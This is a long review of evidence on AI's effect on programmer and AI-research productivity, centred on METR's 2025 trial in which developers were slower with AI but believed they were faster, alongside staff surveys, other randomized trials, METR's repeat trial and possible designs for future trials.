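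Redwood thought a 4x uplift was very unlikely. It guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55x, and it believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Anthropic concluded that 4x on individual tasks implied an overall pace below 2x. It also estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood's formula gives only about 5.3x. The disagreement is easier to understand if the staff's 4x was a loose impression rather than an estimate of researcher uplift, because 40x on that scale might correspond to a much smaller true uplift. Anthropic later published more about the survey in its system card for Opus 4.7.

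Redwood's complaint about definitions still stands, but progress has since been faster than at least one of its researchers expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, whereas METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This does not confirm the 4x figure for Mythos Preview, because staff had stronger models by October and METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. But it does make it harder to dismiss large uplifts solely on the grounds that their consequences would be dramatic.

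### Why surveys are still useful

METR argues that surveys are flawed but useful alongside other evidence. They are cheap and quick, so companies can run them as soon as staff start using a new model. Trials cost much more and may become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks participants do without AI will require increasing amounts of extra effort. Surveys can also cover tasks that people refuse to do without AI. Developers in METR's second trial often kept such tasks out of the experiment.

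Outsiders have few alternatives to staff surveys for models that a company has not released. Redwood was unhappy with the 4x figure partly because it was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Redwood wanted better surveys, preferably run by a third party, rather than no surveys.

Anthropic gives another reason to take its staff's answers seriously. The tasks they avoid giving Claude, such as those that depend on a lot of unwritten context, closely resemble the ones where METR found that AI performed poorly in the 2025 trial. Staff who choose tasks well could therefore see real gains even though the trial's developers did not. This is plausible, but those developers were also free to work without AI whenever they liked, and they still misjudged how much it helped.

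METR and Redwood both want companies to define exactly what they are asking about, but they disagree on whom to ask. METR suggests managers or people who study productivity within the company, since they may be less biased about gains than staff reporting their own. Redwood prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. These employees would probably misread the question less often, but they may also have strong views about how fast AI is advancing.

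METR also suggests a way to make answers more honest. Researchers would ask people how much money they would accept to go without AI for a month, then actually take AI away from some of them, chosen at random.

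## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. This is the main reason to doubt programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and is no guide to how current tools affect speed. The misjudgment is a separate result, because the developers' belief would have been wrong even if AI had made no difference to their speed.

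### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues looked for programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They approached people through professional networks, Reddit forums and GitHub, and 51 filled in an interest survey. The results cover 16 developers. METR left out three others, two because their projects had paused development and one because of widespread cheating.

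The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and had contributed 1,500 changes to it.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

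On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. METR supplied subscriptions and taught everyone the basics during a 30-minute call. Developers usually used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model, but they could use search engines.

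Developers recorded their screens and noted how long they actively worked on each task. They gave one figure for the work up to submitting a pull request and another for any changes they made after a colleague had reviewed it. The sum is the hands-on time needed to get a change ready to merge. It includes time spent fixing code after review, even if the code was quick to write, but excludes time spent waiting for the review.

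### The result and the forecasts

A plain comparison of averages shows that the AI tasks took 34% longer. But chance had put slightly bigger tasks on the AI side. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's advance estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The coefficient b measures the difference between the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast, and e^b − 1 is the proportional change in time. The trial's result, 19% more time with AI, corresponds to a b of about 0.174. The 95% confidence interval for the change in time runs from +2% to +39%.

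As a rough check of the correction, dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 116/106, gives 1.22, so the difference in task size explains most of the drop from 34% to 19%. Using the forecasts this way does not bias the comparison, because developers made them before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

METR also asked outside experts to predict the result while the trial was still running. It gave them a detailed description of the design and the projects, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer.

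| Estimate | Time change | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, average forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts, average forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers, before doing the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The economists' forecasts ranged from 80% less time to 82% more. The most pessimistic forecast from the machine learning experts was no change. The developers, who knew their own projects, came closer than the experts but also wrongly expected AI to save time.

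### Where the time went

METR had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. After discarding recordings with technical problems, cheating or times that did not match the developer's report, METR had usable labels for 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code, reading and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. Together, these would take about 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, not counting time spent on prompts. These shares may not hold for long tasks, because the labelers started with the shorter recordings.

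Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

One of the five supported causes of the slowdown is the developers' optimism about AI. Being allowed to use AI should not have slowed them down, because anyone who noticed a slowdown could have stopped using it, but they seem not to have noticed. Their optimism explains why the slowdown persisted, but not why working with AI was slower in the first place.

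The other four causes concern how well AI suited the work:

- **Familiarity with the code.** Developers slowed down more on kinds of task they knew well and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. AI did help with unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never used a particular feature of the version-control program Git, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.
- **Large, old projects.** Developers reported that the AI made stray edits elsewhere in the code, which they then had to find and remove, and that it struggled with very long files.
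- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and writing it by hand.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** An experienced maintainer knows, for example, that an odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it. The AI had no way of knowing this, and developers found such things hard to explain in a prompt.

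The evidence for these causes is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. METR split a small sample into even smaller groups in many different ways, so some differences between groups will have arisen by chance. The researchers describe the analysis as speculative.

Two participants described the same problems before anyone knew the result. Well-Typed (2025), a company that specializes in Haskell, published an account by Matthew Pickering, who worked on the build tool Cabal, with the views of Sam Derbyshire, who worked on GHC. Pickering found that the AI often wrote plausible code based on the wrong idea, and called this "the biggest waste of time". The whole design of such code was usually wrong, though it was tempting to repair it. Many fixes in Cabal require precise changes to a few lines, which the AI did badly without help.

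Pickering also had clear successes with AI. ChatGPT quickly found the likely cause of a fault in the project's automated testing setup, which Pickering barely knew. AI also helped produce a short script that would have taken several hours by hand, because Pickering did not know the scripting language. Both cases fit METR's finding that AI helped most where the developer knew least. A developer who remembers saving a few hours like this but forgets the many small delays could easily conclude that AI had saved time overall.

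### Objections to the slowdown

The trial had only sixteen developers, but METR assigned tasks rather than people to the two conditions, so it could compare each developer's AI tasks with their other tasks. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two extreme cases are unlikely to have produced the result.

Tasks done by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the trial's 246 tasks may provide less information than 246 independent tasks would. Becker and colleagues recalculated the confidence interval with several methods that allow for this. Most gave similar intervals, but one that resampled both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero. The trial is good evidence that these developers did not get the speedup of 20% or more that they expected, and weaker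 evidence that AI slowed them down at all.

Many critics blamed the slowdown on a lack of practice. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Neither Pickering nor Derbyshire was experienced in programming with AI, and Pickering found the choice of tools overwhelming at first. METR found few signs that practice helped. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made no meaningful difference to the result.

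The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was an exception, taking roughly 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks moves the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether experienced users benefit. The trial makes it unlikely that a few more hours of training would have removed the slowdown, but it provides little evidence about people with hundreds of hours of practice.

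The experiment may also have pushed people to use AI too much. Pickering wrote that METR encouraged participants to use AI as much as possible on the tasks that allowed it, but METR's written instructions let them choose their tools. Several other developers said that being in a study had sometimes led them to overuse AI. Those who described themselves as experimenting, or as using as much AI as possible, slowed down more than those who worked as usual, but METR did not consider the difference clear. If overuse was common, the trial overstated how much AI slowed down ordinary work. However, developers used no AI model in about a sixth of the recorded tasks that allowed one, so overuse was not universal.

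The participants chose the tasks, which raises two concerns. The first is that the tasks may not have been typical of their work. Developers told METR that the tasks were normal but on the small side, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Small, well-defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit an expert who knows exactly what to change, so it is unclear whether this made AI look more or less helpful. The second is that developers may have held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, as many did in METR's repeat trial.

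Developers who rely heavily on AI may also have stayed out of the trial because they would have lost it for half their work, a point METR added in a revised version of the paper. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant later said it would make them unlikely to join another such study.

Forecasts also miss some of the variation between tasks. A task that looks like half an hour of work can take four hours, and the AI group may have had more than its share of these. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, and the confidence interval already allows for this kind of chance difference. Several other estimates of the effect, some using the forecasts and some not, all showed a slowdown.

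AI could still have been worthwhile if developers used the extra time to produce better or more ambitious work. The tasks they did with AI contained more code, but that alone does not show that the work was better or more ambitious. Developers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required slowed down less than those who said it had not. If extra work explained the slowdown, one would expect the opposite, though this comparison relies on developers' own reports of what they did.

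METR also did not find that AI made the code worse. The developers all said they submitted only high-quality changes, and the researchers saw no obvious difference between pull requests from tasks with and without AI. After review, tasks with AI needed another 15 minutes of work on average, and tasks without it needed another 9. METR could not distinguish this six-minute difference from chance, and it is small compared with the two hours that a task took on average.

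The developers were very wrong about their speed, but their recorded times are more trustworthy because noting how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. METR also checked the times against the length of the screen recordings. For the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own figures.

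Hourly pay is a weaker objection. It gave developers no reason to hurry, but it applied equally to tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't. METR considered paying a bonus for each completed task but rejected the idea because developers might have split up their work or lowered their standards.

Several remaining explanations fared badly:

- **An unfamiliar editor.** Developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI.
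- **Cheating.** METR found AI use in only 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks that did not allow it, and at least one case looked accidental.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.
- **Missing reviews.** Reviewers had not looked at 27 pull requests by the end of the study, so METR filled in the average time for later corrections. Extreme assumptions in either direction put the slowdown at 14% or 23%.

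These checks show that the result does not depend on one questionable decision by the researchers, though they do not make the sample larger or more representative.

### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues expected people to overgeneralize from the slowdown and listed claims that their evidence does not support. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up most programmers, or that it is useless outside software. They thought their results were consistent with large gains on new projects and in unfamiliar code, which lack the features that probably made developers slower with AI in the trial. They also thought that some of the 16 developers probably benefited from AI.

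The researchers did not claim to have tested the best possible use of the models available at the time. Cursor normally had a model produce only a few thousand tokens (word fragments). Other methods run many attempts in parallel and keep the best one, which costs more but can give better results. The trial provides no evidence about how fast people would have been with those methods.

METR (2025) acknowledged a tension between the slowdown and its own earlier research, in which AI systems working alone completed software tasks that take people one to two hours. Early results from a follow-up suggested a reason. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change for some of the projects in the trial, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of these attempts would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but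 a maintainer would have to finish them before merging. For someone who knows the code well, finishing them can take longer than starting from scratch.

The researchers also said that future models might speed up the same people on the same projects. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the trial was already somewhat out of date when METR published it that July. By February 2026, METR believed that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier, although problems with its repeat trial left the size of the gain unclear. Models have improved a great deal since then. The 19% slowdown is now useful as a starting point for tracking change, but not as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed today.

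### Misjudged speed as a separate result

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they needed 80 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies they needed 119. The gap is 39 percentage points, and the work took about 1.5 times as long as they thought.

The evidence that developers misjudged their speed is statistically stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, a 2% increase in time, they were wrong by 22 percentage points. METR considered leading with the misjudgment for this reason, and because it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. It led with the slowdown instead because that was a real measurement, and leading with it would not play down the result or its conflict with METR's earlier work.

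Before doing the tasks, developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still mistakenly believed it had saved 20%. The 20% figure comes from an exit survey that asked each developer for one overall estimate across many tasks, and some exit interviews took place up to six weeks after the developer's last task. Estimates made straight after each task might have been more accurate.

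The developers were better at comparing tasks than at estimating how AI affected their overall speed. Their time forecasts were reasonably good, correlating at about 0.6 with actual times in both conditions. They also had some idea of where AI would help. They did not slow down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. Survey respondents could therefore be right about which tasks AI helps with most but far off about how much time it saves them.

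Becker and colleagues suggest that some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One developer said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they found some value in it. Pickering planned to continue using AI. Derbyshire found it useful but worried that programmers would think less deeply about design and lose their shared understanding of the code. If people mistake ease for speed, they will overestimate the time they save, but the trial did not test this explanation directly.

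It would be a mistake to correct other surveys by the size of this error. Someone who reports a 4x speedup is claiming to need 75% less time. Subtracting 39 percentage points reduces that saving to 36%, a speedup of about 1.6x, while dividing 4x by 1.5 gives about 2.7x. The trial gives no basis for choosing between these methods, because its participants were judging modest effects from much weaker tools. People may find it easier to notice a saving of several hours than a difference of 20 minutes, so their errors may be proportionally smaller when AI helps a lot. But agents let people work on several things at once, which makes it harder to know how long each one took.

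## Other trials with programmers, and why they have become hard to run

Before METR's 2025 trial, most experiments had found that AI saved programmers time, with estimates from about a fifth to more than half. Those experiments tested tools that suggest code or answer questions, and many programmers have since moved to coding agents. Trials of agents are scarce, partly because many programmers no longer want to do half their work without AI. METR ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its trial.

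### Early trials of code completion

The best-known figure comes from an experiment run more than four years ago, in May and June 2022. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to use GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested lines of code as a programmer typed. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. Programmers were timed until their code passed twelve automatic tests.

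People who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 56% less time, or a speedup of 2.26x. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.3x to 9x.

The interval is so wide partly because only 35 people in each group finished the task and the survey. Another 10 people dropped out of the Copilot group and 15 out of the other. Leaving them out weakens the randomization, because they may have differed from those who finished. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had a stronger reason to hurry than most employees do. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

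Unlike the developers in METR's trial, participants underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average. But the group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average estimate. The estimates may therefore reflect what people expected from such a tool more than what they noticed while using it.

*Vibe Coding* calls this result the most repeated productivity number in the literature it reviewed, and adds that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain. One of these studies, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), took place at Google in the summer of 2024. The researchers wanted a task closer to real work, so they asked 96 Google engineers to edit ten existing files, with 474 lines of code, to make a fictional product log its messages. Half of the engineers could use three AI features of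 Google's code editor, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings and wrote code from a description.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others 114, a time change of −16%. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated −21%, or a speedup of 1.27x. The interval for that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant by the usual test, but the adjusted one narrowly missed significance, so the trial is moderate evidence of a gain and weak evidence about its size. Google was also evaluating its own tools, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the results.

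Both experiments measured a single task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead analyzed months of ordinary work at three companies that were deciding whether to adopt Copilot. These trials included 1,746 developers at Microsoft, 320 at the consulting firm Accenture and 3,054 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. At Microsoft and Accenture, access to Copilot was assigned at random. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within a couple of months, in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week.

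Many people ignored the invitation to use Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the share passed 40% only after two reminders. A plain comparison of invited and uninvited developers would therefore understate Copilot's effect on the people who used it. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in usage. For example, if invitations raised usage by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the implied gain for users would be 25%. The method assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it.

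Across the three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%). The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

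Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access.

### Trials since late 2024

Programmers could lose the time they save with AI if the code it writes is hard to change later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. Whether the original code had been written with AI made no significant difference to how long they took or to the quality of the resulting code.

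The median time in the first phase was 30.7% lower with AI, a speedup of 1.44x. This comparison was not randomized. The researchers gave AI to people who already liked using it and had the others work without it, partly because people who work in their preferred way are less likely to break the rules. The two groups may have differed in many other ways.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked whether programmers who use AI learn less. They did the work through a research fellowship program at Anthropic. Their 52 participants regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, and half could ask a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

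According to Anthropic, the AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The time limit probably hides part of the gain, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Shen and Tamkin attribute the lack of a clear speedup to time spent using the assistant, since some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The four participants who had the assistant write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average but scored only 39% on the quiz.

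Neither trial tested coding agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) still described every productivity study in its review as a study of code completion or chat. Among newer work on agents, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that they improve productivity but harm programmers' understanding, which suggests that Shen and Tamkin's concern about learning also applies to agents. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes an experiment in which 20 experienced Copilot users completed some tasks with Copilot and others with an agent called OpenHands. Because the baseline was an older AI tool, the experiment did not measure how much faster programmers work with an agent than by hand.

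### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results beside METR's 2025 trial.

| Trial | Participants | AI tools | Work | Result with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Copilot, 2022 | Set task, new code | 56% less time (2.26x) | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 employees in the combined analysis | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Their normal work | 26% more pull requests | About 6% to 46% more |
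| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Google's editor features, 2024 | Set task, unfamiliar code | 21% less time (1.27x) | 40% less to 3% more |
| METR's 2025 trial | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Their own tasks, familiar code | 19% more time (0.84x) | 2% to 39% more |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 Python programmers | Chat with GPT-4o | Set task, new library | About 8% less time (1.09x) | Not clearly different from zero |

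The 2022 experiment found the largest gain and the 2025 trial found a slowdown, although the models of early 2025 were much stronger than the Copilot of 2022. Across the tools in the table, the choice of people and tasks seems to have affected the results more than the quality of the tool did. That may not hold for the agents of 2026, which differ from Copilot's early suggestions far more than Cursor did.

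Familiarity with the code probably explains much of the difference between the trials' results. AI can save a newcomer hours of reading, but it has little to offer an expert who already knows where a change belongs. Even within METR's 2025 trial, AI did worst on the kinds of task that developers knew best. But unfamiliar code does not guarantee a gain, as Shen and Tamkin's trial shows. People who want to understand what they are doing may spend the saved time asking the AI questions.

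Researchers who set a task also tend to favor AI unintentionally. Participants have never seen the code, so researchers have to describe the job completely, which gives an AI model the description it needs. A simple web server is also a standard exercise that probably appears many times in a model's training data. According to Borg and colleagues, staff at ANZ Bank were about 42% faster with Copilot on short Python algorithm problems, another kind of textbook work. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) points out that controlled comparisons have covered few tasks, so one unusual exercise can strongly influence what people believe about AI in general.

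Small details of a set task can also affect the result. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. Screen recordings showed that several people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text, that was unrelated to the new library. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial, and the AI group was no longer clearly faster. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, because the pilot had so few people.

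The evidence is mixed on whether less experienced developers benefit more from AI. Peng et al. and Cui et al. found that they did. At Google, more senior engineers seemed to benefit slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Years in the profession may matter less than knowledge of the particular code. That would fit both the Google result and METR's slowdown, but no trial has separated the two factors.

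Time savings are also hard to compare with gains in output. A 26% rise in pull requests does not mean that AI made coding 1.26x faster. If coding is half the work on each pull request, and the rest, such as discussion and review, takes as long as before, coding would have to go about 1.7x as fast for developers to complete 26% more pull requests in the same hours. Alternatively, the pull requests may have become smaller. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used only five. They considered it infeasible to combine the results statistically.

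Wittig and colleagues also found that opinion-based results were more positive than objective ones. A workplace trial of Copilot with 51 developers, summarized by Borg and colleagues, shows the same split within one project. Computer records showed no statistically significant change in the developers' work, but 84% of those who answered surveys or kept diaries reported positive changes in their daily work. The trial was too small to rule out a real gain that the records missed.

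### METR's repeat trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect of AI was changing. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including small or new ones, where METR's earlier analysis would predict larger gains.

The method was the same as before, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. The time change was −18% for the ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). Some people online presented the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) rejects that reading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The trial does not establish such a boost, because the figure rests on ten people and its interval includes a slowdown.

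Subtracting the old result from the new one also doesn't show how much AI improved, because the two groups differ. The 19% slowdown was an average over all 16 original developers, while the ten who returned were those still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the gains from AI had grown since the first trial. The main reason is that a growing share of developers did not want to work without AI. One developer compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The trial may therefore have lost the people who gain most from AI.

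The developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them told METR that they withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when random assignment barred them from using AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the long tasks, the average time without AI will be too short, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

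Recording time had also become difficult for people who worked on something else while an agent ran. Logging the whole wait makes AI look slow, while logging only the minutes spent giving instructions may leave out the time lost switching back and forth. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions this as a problem for any measure of time per task.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true gain. The missing people and tasks probably do bias the result downward, but the other problems may not. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, which could make the measured gain too high or too low. The lower pay also makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they had high hopes for AI, but some may have refused because $50 an hour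 was not enough.

### How missing tasks can hide a large gain

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are delicate changes to familiar code, where AI hardly helps. The other four are long but routine, and AI does most of the work.

| Tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six delicate changes | 12 | 11.4 | 1.05x |
| Four routine jobs | 20 | 4 | 5x |
| All ten | 32 | 15.4 | 2.08x |

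The developer does not want to risk spending five hours on a job that AI could do in one, so only the six delicate changes enter the trial. Researchers measure a 5% reduction in time, even though AI more than doubles the speed of the developer's work as a whole. Randomization works perfectly among the six tasks. Collecting more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

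This example is extreme, because the developer withholds every task that suits AI. METR's 30% to 50% is also the share of developers who withheld any tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld may have been much smaller. Suppose ten developers each have the workload in the table and four of them withhold their routine jobs. The trial then covers work that takes 240 hours by hand and 138 hours with AI, a speedup of 1.74x. A trial with this much withholding would still show most of a doubling in speed.

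If the true speedup is 2x, METR's small measured effects would need another explanation. Developers who withheld no tasks may have had few that AI would help with much, or the developers who benefit most from AI may never have joined. Both are plausible, and the trial cannot test either.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looks for signs of these differences in METR's published data and estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. Developers had predicted how much time AI would save on each task before they knew whether they could use it. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where they predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%, a speedup of 1.33x.

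The difference between tasks supports METR's suspicion. If larger expected savings go with larger real ones, the tasks that developers held back would probably have shown bigger gains than the ones they submitted. But TFD tried different cut-offs and chose one hour because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the estimates' uncertainty. The highest of the 57 individual results will also be partly due to luck.

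TFD then made a rough correction for the missing data by assuming that half of all tasks and half of all developers were absent. It added 7 percentage points for missing tasks (the difference between 12% and 5%) and assumed that missing developers matched the best developer in the sample, at 25%. Averaging present and missing tasks gives 9.5% for the typical developer (from 6% and 13%) and 28.5% for the best one (from 25% and 32%). The midpoint is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports, which is a speedup of about 1.25x.

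TFD uses assumptions chosen to favor a large speedup, such as treating half of the tasks as missing. The correction could still be too low, because reanalysis cannot recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted, and TFD assumes that those tasks resemble the most favorable work in the sample. The developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks described a tenfold saving, far larger than any in the data.

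### Designs that might still work

METR lists six ways to continue this research. Three would replace the trial with records of real work, questionnaires, or tests of what agents can do alone. These wouldn't require programmers to work without AI, but they would lose the randomized comparison that made the 2025 trial convincing. The other three would keep the trial but change its design.

One option is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Programmers who would refuse to work without AI for months might accept it for a day. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two such days at a company whose engineers program industrial robots. The engineers had 30 to 60 minutes for each of six set tasks, with an agent or without AI. A researcher timed them, which avoids relying on people to log their own hours. The team leader who judged the solutions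 knew which ones came from the agent, a weakness later experiments could easily fix.

Short experiments cannot include the long jobs on which agents may save the most time, and adding those jobs would be expensive. At $150 an hour, a task costs $300 if it takes 2 hours with AI, and $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without AI. The total cost of the comparison grows as AI improves, even if the cost of the AI condition falls.

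Giving everyone the same task, as in the Copilot and Google experiments, stops people from holding back the work where AI helps most. But it brings back the bias toward self-contained jobs in unfamiliar code, so it can't show how AI affects maintainers working on projects they have known for years. METR's first trial measured that effect unusually well.

Assigning set tasks also doesn't ensure that people follow the rules. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked compliance with screen recordings. AI use in the no-AI group shrinks the measured gain. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 30 with AI, and a quarter of the no-AI group uses AI, that group averages 52.5 minutes, so the measured speedup is 1.75x instead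 of 2x.

Researchers can reduce the temptation by asking for less work without AI. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), 60 students each did just one task with AI and one without, in random order. Each student's work with AI is compared with their own work without it, so differences in skill matter less. Researchers can also let the comparison group use an older model, as METR did in its pilot with a fixed research task, but this measures only the newer model's improvement over the older one.

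METR's third option is to assign AI use by developer instead of by task, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks. As in METR's earlier trials, they would have to list their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. METR expects this design to give less precise results and to make recruitment harder, since participants would risk losing AI for all their work.

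The Google trial gives an idea of how much precision is at stake. A common rule for planning trials sets the number of people needed in each group at about

16 × (standard deviation of log time / log of the speedup)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At Google, the standard deviation was 0.69. Detecting a speedup of 1.27x would have taken about 130 engineers per group, but the trial had 48. Detecting a speedup of 2x, whose logarithm is also 0.69, would take 16 per group. If AI now helps as much as many programmers believe, a trial that assigns people could be small.

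Researchers would probably have to pay a good deal more than $50 an hour to persuade some programmers to give up AI completely for a trial, since the median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep it.

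## Records of code written, merged and released

Records of ordinary work aren't affected by the refusals that weakened METR's second trial, and they can cover thousands of people using current tools on tasks of any length. But researchers still have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI, using earlier months, other developers, or AI-generated guesses of how long the work would have taken.

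The gains in these records are large for single tasks and lines of code, smaller for pull requests, and smaller still for released software.

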